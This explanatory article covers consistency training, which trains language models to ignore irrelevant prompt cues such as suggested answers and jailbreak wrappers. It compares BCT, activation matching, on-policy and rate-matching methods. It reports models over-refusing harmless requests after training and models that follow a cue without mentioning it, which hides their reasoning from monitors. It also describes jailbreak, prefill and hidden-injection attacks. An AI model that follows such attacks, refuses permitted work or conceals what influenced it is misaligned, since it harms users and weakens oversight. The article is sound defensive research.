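# Equal rates or identical responses: how strictly to train a language model to ignore a cue

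## What does it mean for a model to ignore a cue?

Language models often change their answers because of something in the prompt that should make no difference. For example, a model that would otherwise answer D to a multiple-choice question may answer B if the user adds "I think the answer is B". The added sentence is a cue, which is a feature of the prompt that the developer does not want to influence a given behaviour. Other cues can include an answer planted earlier in the conversation or signs that the prompt belongs to a test. The usual remedy is consistency training, which trains the model to behave the same with and without the cue. But "the same" has several meanings. One developer may only need the model to pick the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue over a large set of questions, while another may want the response to each question to stay unchanged. A model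 can meet the looser standard even if the cue changes its answer to every question.

The effect is common and sometimes large. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, define a cue more narrowly, as text that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. On questions that two small open models got wrong unaided, the models followed a suggested answer more than half the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) appended "In my opinion the right answer is…" with a wrong answer and a justification. Average relative performance fell by 7% with one kind of justification, by 11% with another, and by 34% when the justification was a mistaken solution that one of the models had written. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) covers 106 models, and every model's answers varied with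 the user's tone.

### Prompts, samples and response distributions

A prompt is all the text a model receives, including the question, any instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and, at the usual settings, draws one at random, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different responses. For each prompt x, the model therefore has a response distribution, π(y | x), which gives the probability of every possible response y.

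Outsiders can seldom read these probabilities directly. Checks in July 2026 for *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that Anthropic's main API has never exposed them, and that xAI's accepts requests for them but returns none for its current models. So most people estimate the distribution by running the prompt many times. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives a real case where a user asks whether it was wrong not to tip when picking up food. Without the user's opinion, the model answered "No" in 14 of 15 samples. With an opposing opinion added, it answered "Yes" in 4 of 5. If those frequencies are right, a tester who sampled each prompt only once would miss the change about one time in four.

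The request without the cue is the clean prompt, the request with it is the cued prompt, and together they form a prompt pair. To compare the two, a developer picks a behaviour, such as giving the suggested answer, and sets T(y) = 1 if response y shows it and 0 if not. (Nobody suggests anything in the clean prompt, so there one counts the option that the cued prompt names.) The behaviour rate over N samples of one prompt is then

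p = (1/N) Σⱼ T(yⱼ).

### From equal averages to equal responses

Take a fixed set of n prompt pairs. In pair i the clean prompt xᵢ has the behaviour rate pᵢ and the cued prompt xᵢ′ has the rate pᵢ′, both meaning the true rates that endless sampling would reveal. The weakest constraint is *aggregate parity*, which asks only that the averages over the whole set agree:

(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ′ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ.

Many published scores measure how far a model is from ignoring a cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) measured how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the user suggests it than when the user doesn't. For GPT-3.5, the gap was 23 percentage points.

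Now suppose that the set holds 50 medical and 50 legal questions, and that the model gives the suggested answer at these rates:

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 50 medical questions | 30% | 50% |
| 50 legal questions | 30% | 10% |
| All 100 questions | 30% | 30% |

The cue makes the model give the user's suggested answer 20 points more often in medicine and 20 points less often in law, so the shifts cancel and aggregate parity holds exactly. This cancellation depends on the mix of questions. With 80 medical and 20 legal questions, the same model would give the suggested answer 42% of the time with the cue and still 30% without it.

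*Subgroup parity* closes this gap by asking for equal averages within each subset S from a chosen collection:

(1/|S|) Σ pᵢ′ = (1/|S|) Σ pᵢ, summing over the pairs i in S, for every S in the collection.

If the collection contains "medical" and "legal", the model above fails, but the requirement covers only the subsets in the collection. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that accepts all the black men and white women in an evenly mixed population, and no one else. It accepts 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, but no black women. A language model could likewise pass checks by field and by question length but fail on long medical questions. Opposite effects could also cancel out within a field, between groups of questions that a developer would not think to separate. If the cue raised the rate to 60% on 25 of the medical questions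 and lowered it to zero on the other 25, the medical average would stay at 30%.

*Per-prompt rate parity* removes cancellation between prompts altogether:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ for every pair i.

Per-prompt rate parity is subgroup parity with each subset shrunk to a single pair. It is an instance-level constraint because it applies to each prompt separately, whereas aggregate and subgroup parity are distribution-level constraints because they restrict averages over many prompts.

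Equal rates of the chosen behaviour don't show that other behaviours are unchanged. For example, a model might answer C in 70% of samples and B in 30% on the clean prompt, but A in 70% and B in 30% when the user suggests B. The rate of B is the same, but the model's usual answer has changed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) allows for such cases, where the model switches from its own choice to an option that the user did not suggest. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also point out that once a graded behaviour has more than two values, equal means no longer guarantee equal distributions. A model that always scores an essay 3 out of 5 has the same mean as one that gives 1 half the time and 5 the other half.

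*Response invariance* is the strict form of an instance-level constraint:

π(y | xᵢ′) = π(y | xᵢ) for every response y and every pair i.

Response invariance requires the model to give each possible response with the same probability whether or not the cue is present. This applies to the reasoning and tone as well as the final answer. It also rules out verbalisation, where the model mentions the cue, because a remark about the user's suggestion would make no sense after a clean prompt. Response invariance differs from per-prompt rate parity only in how many behaviours the developer names. Requiring equal rates on each prompt for every conceivable behaviour, including "gives exactly this response", would be the same as requiring response invariance.

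Some training methods have aims that sound even stricter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, want a model to "behave identically" with and without the cue. They pursue this through identical text or identical activations, the numbers the network computes internally to predict the next token. Taken literally, identical text is too strict a requirement for a model that samples, because two independent runs always match only if the model has a single possible response, and most models vary their responses even to the same prompt. In practice, the text from the prompt without the cue serves as a training target, so the requirement is close to response invariance.

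Requiring identical activations is stricter in a different way. If the activations match wherever the response draws on them, the output probabilities match too, but different internal computations can also produce the same output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a user's opinion enters the activations at the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer. A model could in principle encode the opinion there, discard it later and still satisfy response invariance, but a requirement of identical activations would rule out encoding it at all.

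The words "wherever the response draws on them" matter. Irpan and colleagues ran a small model on the cued prompt and replaced its activations at every layer with those from the clean prompt, but only up to the start of the response. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. They attributed the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the cue while generating its response.

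### Which constraint implies which

Over a fixed set of prompt pairs, each stricter condition implies the next looser one. Response invariance implies per-prompt rate parity for any behaviour that a grader can identify from the response alone, because the rate is the sum of π(y | x) T(y) over all responses. Per-prompt rate parity implies subgroup parity for any choice of subgroups, because rates that are equal on every pair have equal averages over any subset. Subgroup parity implies aggregate parity as long as the subgroups divide the whole set between them, as medicine and law do. The examples above show why none of the converses holds.

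If the rates are equal within each field, they are also equal in the aggregate, because pairing gives each field exactly as many cued prompts as clean ones. Data about people rarely have that property. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) retells the best-known case. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The subgroups were about equal and the aggregate was not, which is the reverse of the medical and legal example and cannot happen with prompt pairs.

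"Distribution" can refer to two different averages. A rate of 30% over 50 questions may mean that the model always gives the suggested answer on 15 of them and never on the other 35, or that it gives the suggested answer in 30% of samples on each question. A distribution-level constraint applies to the average over questions, so it does not distinguish these cases. When Imran and colleagues write that a language model "defines a distribution over responses", they mean repeated samples of one prompt. In their example, a model picks the cued option in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it on the same question. Their method, rate matching (RMCT), compares such rates pair by pair, so despite its name it aims at per-prompt rate parity and not at aggregate parity. They also give the extreme case of cancellation, in which a model switches towards the cued answer on half its questions and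 away from it on the other half. Its aggregate gap is zero, but its switch rate (the share of prompts on which adding the cue changes the answer) is 100%.

### Counterparts in algorithmic fairness

Researchers who study the fairness of automated decisions, such as those in lending or admissions, faced the same choice between averages and individuals much earlier. *Statistical parity* requires that each group receive a decision at the same rate. Aggregate parity is the same requirement, with clean and cued prompts as the groups and a behaviour as the decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, judged statistical parity insufficient on its own, partly because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets.

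They proposed *individual fairness* instead, under which similar individuals receive similar distributions of decisions:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) is the distribution of decisions for individual x, and d(x, y) measures how different two individuals are for the task at hand. D measures the difference between two distributions, for instance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For people, d is hard to justify. For prompts, the developer chooses it. Calling the cue irrelevant sets d to zero for each pair of cued and clean prompts, so their two distributions must be identical. This requirement is per-prompt rate parity if the only outcomes that count are "suggested answer" and "any other answer", and response invariance if every distinct response counts as an outcome. Dwork and colleagues also proved that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity only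 to the extent that the two groups are close under d. That condition holds automatically here because each cued prompt has a clean partner at distance zero.

*Counterfactual fairness* comes closest to the idea of ignoring a cue. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally,

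P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a),

for every decision y and every alternative value a′, where Ŷ is the decision, A the protected attribute and X everything else on record. To evaluate the right-hand side, one infers the person's hidden background factors from the record, sets A to the new value, and recomputes everything that A influences. All of this requires an assumed causal model. In one of their examples, people of a certain race more often drive red cars but have no more accidents than others. An insurer that prices by car colour is then unfair even if it never looks at race, because changing the race in the model changes the car as well.

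Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text and other data in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They require that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), meaning that a prediction f stays the same when an irrelevant factor z changes and the input X changes with it. Certain conditions on averages are necessary but not sufficient for this, which agrees with the order of strictness above. They add that no one can check the requirement itself in ordinary observational data, which contain only one version of each input.

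A tester can easily delete a cue such as "I think the answer is B", run the prompt again, and compare the responses. Nobody can do the same with a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the obstacle is more than practical, because many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to have that status in a society. In their view, a causal model that changes sex but holds its social meaning fixed rests on a conceptual error. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise conclude that, for the most part, social categories may not admit such manipulation. The objection doesn't apply to edits to text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They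 note that swapping the word is a well-defined intervention because it changes the sentence without changing anyone's actual identity.

The advantage has limits. There may be several clean prompts to choose from, and the choice can change the result. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, the same models look mostly resistant to a leading question when measured against one neutral wording and evenly balanced against another. Some cues have no clean prompt. Imran and colleagues observe that a feature can be spread across the whole text, so that deleting a string of words doesn't remove it. Signs that a prompt is a test are often spread out in this way.

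A model should not always treat two texts that differ in one phrase the same way. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so giving both the same toxicity score would be a mistake. It may also be wrong for a model to ignore a user's suggestion that happens to be right. The constraints defined here don't distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, because they compare the model only with its own behaviour on the clean prompt.

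## How is a model trained to give the same response with and without a cue?

A developer can train a model to give the cued prompt the same response it gave to the clean prompt. This requires no correct answers, because the model's own responses are the training targets. Some methods match the text of the response, while others match the activations inside the network or the probability of each token. Each method leaves some differences in how the model handles the two prompts unconstrained.

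### Copying the clean response

Chua and colleagues introduced the text version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in 2024. An example from Irpan and colleagues shows the steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, "What is 2+2?"
2. Sample the model's own response, "4".
3. Add a cue, which gives "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?"
4. Fine-tune the model (adjust its weights by further training) to produce "4" on the cued prompt.

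Let π₀ be the original model, π the model during training, and y the response that π₀ gave to the clean prompt x. On the cued prompt x′, BCT minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is the standard loss for learning to reproduce a text token by token. If the model gives "4" a probability of 60% on the cued prompt, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At 95% it falls to 0.05.

The copied text usually includes reasoning as well as an answer. In one of Chua and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 responds to the clean prompt by reasoning that oil spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, and picks option A. When a cue favours B, it argues instead that oil can break down and add nutrients. BCT trains the model to write the argument for A even when the cue favours B. Since that argument never mentions the cue, BCT also discourages the model from mentioning the cue.

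Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, half of them with reasoning. The cue pointed to a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right. A cue that was always wrong could have taught the model to avoid whatever the user suggested, and they wanted its reasoning to be unrelated to the cue. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, to preserve its general abilities. They trained a control model the same way, but on clean prompts only.

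On types of question absent from training, GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the prompt suggested it. BCT cut this gap to 3 points, while the control cut it to 16. Training on this one cue also reduced the average effect of eight others from 43 points to 27. One of these was a black square that marked the right answer in the worked examples and a wrong answer in the final question.

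BCT did not help with every irrelevant feature. When the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order changed its verdict 49% of the time, compared with 51% before training. Its answers also varied as much as before across ten paraphrases of the same question. BCT therefore seems to have taught the model to disregard certain kinds of added text rather than to answer consistently in general. The model also sometimes disregarded text it should have used, and its accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

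The target responses should come from the model being trained, not from an older one. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses that GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues' study. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When the targets were Gemini's own responses, accuracy fell only to 89.1%.

### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT). In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, every token has a vector that each layer reads and adds to. This running total is the residual stream. ACT trains the model to have the same residual stream on the cued prompt as on the clean one:

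L = average over l and t of ‖h(x′)[l, t] − h₀(x)[l, t]‖².

Here h(x′)[l, t] is the vector at layer l and token t of the cued prompt, and h₀(x)[l, t] is the vector that the original model computes for the matching token of the clean prompt. Because the clean vectors stay fixed during training, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computes and stores them once.

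The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares only the tokens they share at the end, which in the example above are those of "What is 2+2?" A token's vector can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so in the cued prompt the vectors for "What is 2+2?" can carry information about the expert's answer. ACT tries to remove that information. If the cue comes last, the prompts share few tokens at the end. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching all positions, but the model's behaviour diverged.

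ACT constrains the model's activations at the end of the prompt but not the response, so the model can still draw on the cue directly while generating. BCT constrains the response but not the activations. On Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, BCT pushed the clean and cued activations further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Both methods made the model more resistant to suggested answers, but through different internal changes.

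Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on prompts that suggest a wrong answer and on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in something like a role-play to get the model to comply. For jailbreaks, the wrapper is the cue and the bare request is the clean prompt. The jailbreak training data included only pairs where the model refused the bare request but complied with the wrapped one.

| Share of prompts on which the model… | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
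|---|---|---|---|
| avoids the suggested wrong answer (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| avoids the suggested wrong answer (Gemma 3 27B) | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| complies with a jailbreak (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| complies with a jailbreak (Gemma 3 27B) | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| answers a harmless request that looks harmful (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
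| answers a harmless request that looks harmful (Gemma 3 27B) | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |

The two methods did about equally well on suggested answers, though Gemini had little room to improve. BCT was far better against jailbreaks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. This is unsurprising, since every target response in the jailbreak data was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding suitable examples of harmless requests would fix this, but they didn't test it. The last two rows are based on only 105 prompts.

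### Matching parts of a layer

Each layer adds to the residual stream through two components. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) built one training method for each component.

Their MLP method takes the vector m that the MLP computes midway through its work on a clean-prompt token, and the corresponding vector m′ from the cued prompt. It minimises

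1 − (m′ · m) / (‖m′‖ ‖m‖),

averaged over layers and shared tokens. This is zero whenever the two vectors point in the same direction, even if one is longer. ACT also penalises a difference in length, but it acts on the running total and does not require each component's contribution to match.

The attention method compares where the model looks. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. If P is this division on the clean prompt and Q the division on the cued prompt, the loss is their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

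½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q),

averaged over layers, heads and tokens. KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/M) under P, and it is zero only if P and M are identical. The attention method constrains which tokens a head draws on but not what it retrieves from them. If a shared token's vector has already absorbed the cue, a head with unchanged weights can still pass that information on.

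For suggested answers, attention matching worked best on one test and ACT on another. Averaged over five open models, attention matching shrank the gap to 2% of its original size on held-out prompts, and MLP matching shrank it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. Attention matching and ACT also did best on jailbreaks, which conflicts with Irpan and colleagues' finding that BCT was much stronger there. The two teams used different models and training set-ups, so it is still unclear how the methods rank on jailbreaks.

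BCT had a clear advantage when the problem lay in the response or in the course of a long conversation:

- In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely". On Llama 3.1 8B this raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points. The increase was still 50 points after ACT and 46 after attention matching, but zero after a version of BCT. Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the prefilled words leave the activations on the prompt exactly as they were, and methods that match those activations have nothing to correct.
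- After a user had rejected 20 answers in a row, Gemma 3 27B wrote highly distressed responses in 62% of ordinary conversations. BCT reduced this to zero, while the other three methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt was just the opening question, so most of the conversation had no clean counterpart to match.
- A Gemma model that had read 32 individually harmless facts about a harmful figure, such as a dictator, took on that identity 93% of the time. BCT and MLP matching both reduced this to zero. MLP matching also lowered the model's safety score from 90 to 60 out of 100 when the facts described harmless people, whereas BCT did no such damage.

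Gautam and colleagues conclude that activation methods suit cues that wrap around an otherwise unchanged prompt, and that BCT suits problems that develop over the response. This fits what each method constrains, because training on a response to copy gives the model a target at every step, even when no matching activations exist.

### Scoring the model's own responses

BCT often copies only one response per clean prompt, which may represent the model's response distribution poorly. Suppose a model answers C 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on the clean prompt, and the copied response is C. The BCT loss is lowest, at zero, when the model always answers C on the cued prompt. A model that kept the 70/30 split would satisfy response invariance, but its loss would be −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. With many samples per prompt, about 30% of the copied responses would be B, and the average loss would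 be lowest at the 70/30 split.

BCT also trains the model only to continue clean responses. If the model instead starts with "The user thinks it's B", it has had no training on how to continue.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address both problems. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in its current state. The model responds to the cued prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model then computes how probable each token of that response would have been after the clean prompt. Each token receives the score

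δₜ = log π(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

If the model gives the token "B" a probability of 80% with the cue and the frozen copy gives it 10% without it, then δ = ln 8, or about 2.1, and training makes "B" less likely. When δ is negative, training makes the token more likely.

Summing the scores over a response gives log π(y | x′) − log π₀(y | x). The average of this sum over the model's own responses is

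KL(π(· | x′) ‖ π₀(· | x)),

which is zero only if the two response distributions are identical. In the 70/30 example, a model that keeps the split has a loss of zero, and one that always answers C has a loss of ln(1/0.7), again about 0.36. On-policy training thus favours the model that satisfies response invariance, while copying a single C favours the one that doesn't.

The match is still approximate. In the experiments on sycophancy (here, adopting the user's answer), Han and colleagues sampled only four responses per prompt, using a setting that favours likely tokens. The target is also the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt, so if training changes how the model responds to clean prompts, its clean and cued responses can differ even when the cued ones match the target. BCT and ACT have the same weakness.

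Updating the target during training would address this but can cause other problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) studied a similar method for reasoning tasks and found that a frozen target worked better. When the target was updated, the model learned to write more confident responses, which then became the target for still more confident ones.

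Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with BCT-style fine-tuning on three open models, using 14,222 prompt pairs. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-30B, the fine-tuning data contained one response per question, generated by always taking the most probable token, so less likely answers never appeared as targets. On 6,000 test pairs, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning and 8.1% after on-policy training. Some of those answers would have been wrong in the same way without the cue, so the per-model results below give the aggregate gap and the switch rate instead:

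| | Untrained | Fine-tuning | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: aggregate gap | 10.3 points | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B: switch rate | 15.7% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Nemotron-30B: aggregate gap | 13.3 points | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Nemotron-30B: switch rate | 21.6% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b: aggregate gap | 5.6 points | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b: switch rate | 13.8% | 12.4% | 9.7% |

Fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's aggregate gap by more than a third but hardly affected its switch rate. After on-policy training, the cue still changed about one answer in ten. Most of those changes cancelled out in the average or were to options the user had not suggested. A method that trains for response invariance can therefore come close to aggregate parity while remaining well short of invariance.

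On-policy training also gave better protection against new jailbreaks. Both methods stopped nearly all the jailbreaks in a fixed set, so Han and colleagues trained an attacking model against each defended model. In their detailed results, the attacker succeeded on 17% and 12% of harmful requests against the two fine-tuned Qwen models, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The main text gives lower figures for fine-tuning, 12% and 4%. On gpt-oss-20b, no attack succeeded against either defence, but the fine-tuned model refused many more harmless requests.

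Fine-tuning also harmed other abilities more than on-policy training did. Han and colleagues cite a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as one example of the damage from fine-tuning. In the sycophancy experiments, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 points on each of three general tests after fine-tuning, but about 7 at most after on-policy training. After jailbreak training, the same model's MATH-500 score fell from 90.6% to 6.8% with fine-tuning and to 88.4% with on-policy training.

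On-policy training did not always preserve accuracy so well. After on-policy jailbreak training, Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, almost as low as after fine-tuning (57.4%). Training a model to copy text can also do less damage. Chua and colleagues' BCT lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean prompts by less than two points, with ordinary instructions making up half the training data. Han and colleagues' jailbreak fine-tuning made five to nine passes over 100 harmful requests, and some of the damage they found may come from that recipe rather than from copying itself.

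### A clean prompt and a response worth copying

All these methods need a version of each prompt without the cue, and sometimes none exists. Chua and colleagues give the example of answer order, since a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order. A clean version is easier to make when the cue can be separated from the rest of the input. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) trains models to resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in multimedia inputs. It erases the hidden instruction in place, leaves the surrounding content intact, and uses the original model's behaviour on the result as the training target. Activation methods also need the prompts with and without the cue to share tokens.

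The clean response must also be good enough to copy, because none of the losses measures whether a response is correct or safe. If the clean response is bad, training can teach the model to give it to cued prompts too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only jailbreak pairs where the model had refused the bare request.

When the plain prompt does not produce a good response, a developer can sometimes write a prompt that does. Han and colleagues did this for safety warnings. When a user asked for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, the frozen copy also received a note that children under 24 months should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The model in training received only the question and learned to respond as if the note were there. They acknowledge that this works only if some prompt makes the original model behave correctly, because the method adds no new knowledge.

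## How is a model trained to match rates instead of responses?

A developer who cares only about which answer a model gives can train on the answers alone and leave the reasoning and wording unconstrained. Rate matching (RMCT), the method of Imran and colleagues, trains a model so that, on each question, it gives the answer the cue suggests equally often with and without the cue. Other methods work across the whole dataset, either by penalising differences between outputs with and without the cue, averaged over many inputs, or by choosing training data in which the cue doesn't predict the right answer.

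### Rewarding responses that close the gap

RMCT uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For each question, the steps are:

1. Sample N responses to the clean prompt and N to the cued prompt. Imran and colleagues used N = 128.
2. Set T(y) = 1 if response y ends in the cued answer, and T(y) = 0 if not.
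3. Compute the behaviour rate on each prompt. The clean prompt's rate is the reference, p_ref, and the cued prompt's rate is p.
4. Give each response to the cued prompt the reward r = −(p − p_ref)(T(y) − p).
5. Update the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each reward with the average in its group and makes above-average responses more likely.

The reward comes from the squared gap between the two rates, L = ½(p − p_ref)². If p_ref is held fixed, the gradient of L with respect to the model's weights is (p − p_ref)∇p. Since p is the average of T(y) over the model's responses, ∇p is the average of T(y)∇log π(y | x′). Subtracting the constant p from T(y) leaves this average unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero. Therefore

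∇L = E[(p − p_ref)(T(y) − p) ∇log π(y | x′)].

To shrink L, training moves the weights in the opposite direction. It does this by reinforcing each response in proportion to −(p − p_ref)(T(y) − p), the reward in step 4.

Suppose the model gives the cued answer in 30% of samples on the clean prompt and 70% on the cued prompt. A response with the cued answer gets a reward of −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, and any other response gets −0.4 × (−0.7) = +0.28. Training therefore makes the cued answer less common on the cued prompt until its rate reaches 30%, where every reward is zero. If the rate falls further, to 10%, the cued answer gets +0.18 and other answers get −0.02, so the model gains nothing by avoiding whatever the user suggests.

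The rates are estimated from 128 samples per prompt, so the gap in this example has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. GRPO usually also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. The spread grows in proportion to the gap, so dividing by it removes the gap's size and leaves only its direction. A small gap that arose by chance can then change the model as much as a large real one.

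RMCT trains the model to match rates on each prompt separately, so opposite shifts on different questions do not cancel. If a cue raises the rate of the suggested answer from 30% to 70% on one question and lowers it from 70% to 30% on another, the loss is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08 on each question, and training pushes the rate with the cue down on the first and up on the second.

The reference rate comes from the current model, so it can drift during training. Imran and colleagues describe an optional second reward that ties each reference rate to its value before training. They did not use it, because the cued answer was a randomly chosen wrong option and nothing in the clean prompt distinguished it from the other wrong options. The rate at which the model chose that option on clean prompts could drift only if its answers to those prompts shifted overall, for instance if it became more accurate. They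 did penalise the model for moving far from a fixed copy of itself.

### Prompts with no clean version

BCT needs a clean response to copy, and activation methods need prompts that share tokens. RMCT needs only a behaviour that a program can recognise in the responses to every version of a prompt. The developer chooses which versions serve as references and how to combine their rates, for example by taking the mean or the minimum.

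If no version is clean, all of them can serve as references, and the target is their mean rate. Suppose a multiple-choice question is written with its options in three different orders, and the model picks a particular option in 20%, 40% and 90% of samples. The target is then 50%, so training raises the first two rates and lowers the third. This symmetric method minimises the variance of the rates across the set. It could handle features that a developer cannot delete, such as answer order or signs that a prompt is a test. It could also handle differences in the response, such as the language in which the model reasons. Imran and colleagues propose the symmetric method and these uses, but they tested only the method with a clean reference.

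The method also extends to behaviours with more than two values. For an essay score from 1 to 5, the developer treats each score as its own yes-or-no behaviour, computes five rates and adds up the five rewards. The loss becomes

½ Σₖ (pₖ − p_ref,ₖ)²,

where pₖ is the share of responses with score k. A model that always gives 3 on one prompt, and 1 or 5 with equal probability on the other, has equal mean scores but a loss of ½(0.5² + 1² + 0.5²) = 0.75. The same approach could match the rates of all the options in a multiple-choice question and not just the one the user suggested.

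### Following the cue and mentioning it

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained on one type of cue, an argument for a wrong option. The prompt presented it as someone else's argument and asked the model not to let it bias its answer. The training questions tested logic and common sense.

For testing, they used the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Besides the trained cue, they tried five new ones:

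- a suggested answer
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation
- worked examples with wrong answers
- the misleading black square that Chua and colleagues had used.

They sampled one response to each prompt and measured the towards-cue switch rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the cued answer with the cue but not without it. Among these switched answers, they then counted how many responses mentioned the cue. A model that mentions it less often while still following it has become harder to monitor, because its reasoning no longer shows what moved it. The changes from the untrained models were as follows:

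| | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|
| Switches towards the trained cue | larger fall on both models | smaller fall on both models |
| Switches towards new cues, Llama | fall | similar fall |
| Switches towards new cues, gpt-oss-20b | no significant change | fall |
| Mentions of the trained cue | large fall on both models | fall on gpt-oss-20b only |
| Mentions of new cues | large fall on both models | no significant fall on Llama, rise on gpt-oss-20b |

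BCT failed to reduce gpt-oss-20b's average on new cues mainly because the model became more likely to stick with an answer planted earlier in the conversation. The planted answer was the only cue that spanned several turns.

How the methods rank on the trained cue may depend on the set-up. Gupta and colleagues trained models to answer with a letter and no reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMCT almost entirely stopped the model from following the trained cue, while BCT reduced cue-following the least of the four methods tested. RMCT also did best on new cues for both models, although on Gemma 2 2B much of its lead came from the model's tendency to answer D.

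The fall in mentions under BCT is expected, since the copied text never refers to the cue. RMCT gives two responses the same reward if they end in the same answer, whether or not they mention the cue. In the example above, a response earns +0.28 whether it explicitly rejects the user's suggestion or reaches the same answer without mentioning it.

Two checks support this explanation. Imran and colleagues trained a control version with BCT on clean prompts only, and it mentioned cues about as often as the untrained model, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce mentions. On gpt-oss-20b, mentions fell substantially even though BCT left the average switch rate for new cues about the same. This makes it less likely that mentions fell because BCT had removed the cue's real influence and left mostly chance switches, with no influence to report.

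Training on the model's own responses can still penalize mentions of the cue. The on-policy method of Han and colleagues scores every token, including any that refer to the cue. If the word "suggestion" has a probability of 50% after the cued prompt and 0.1% after the clean one, its score is ln 500, or about 6.2, and training strongly discourages it. A reward that doesn't penalize such mentions has to depend only on the outcome.

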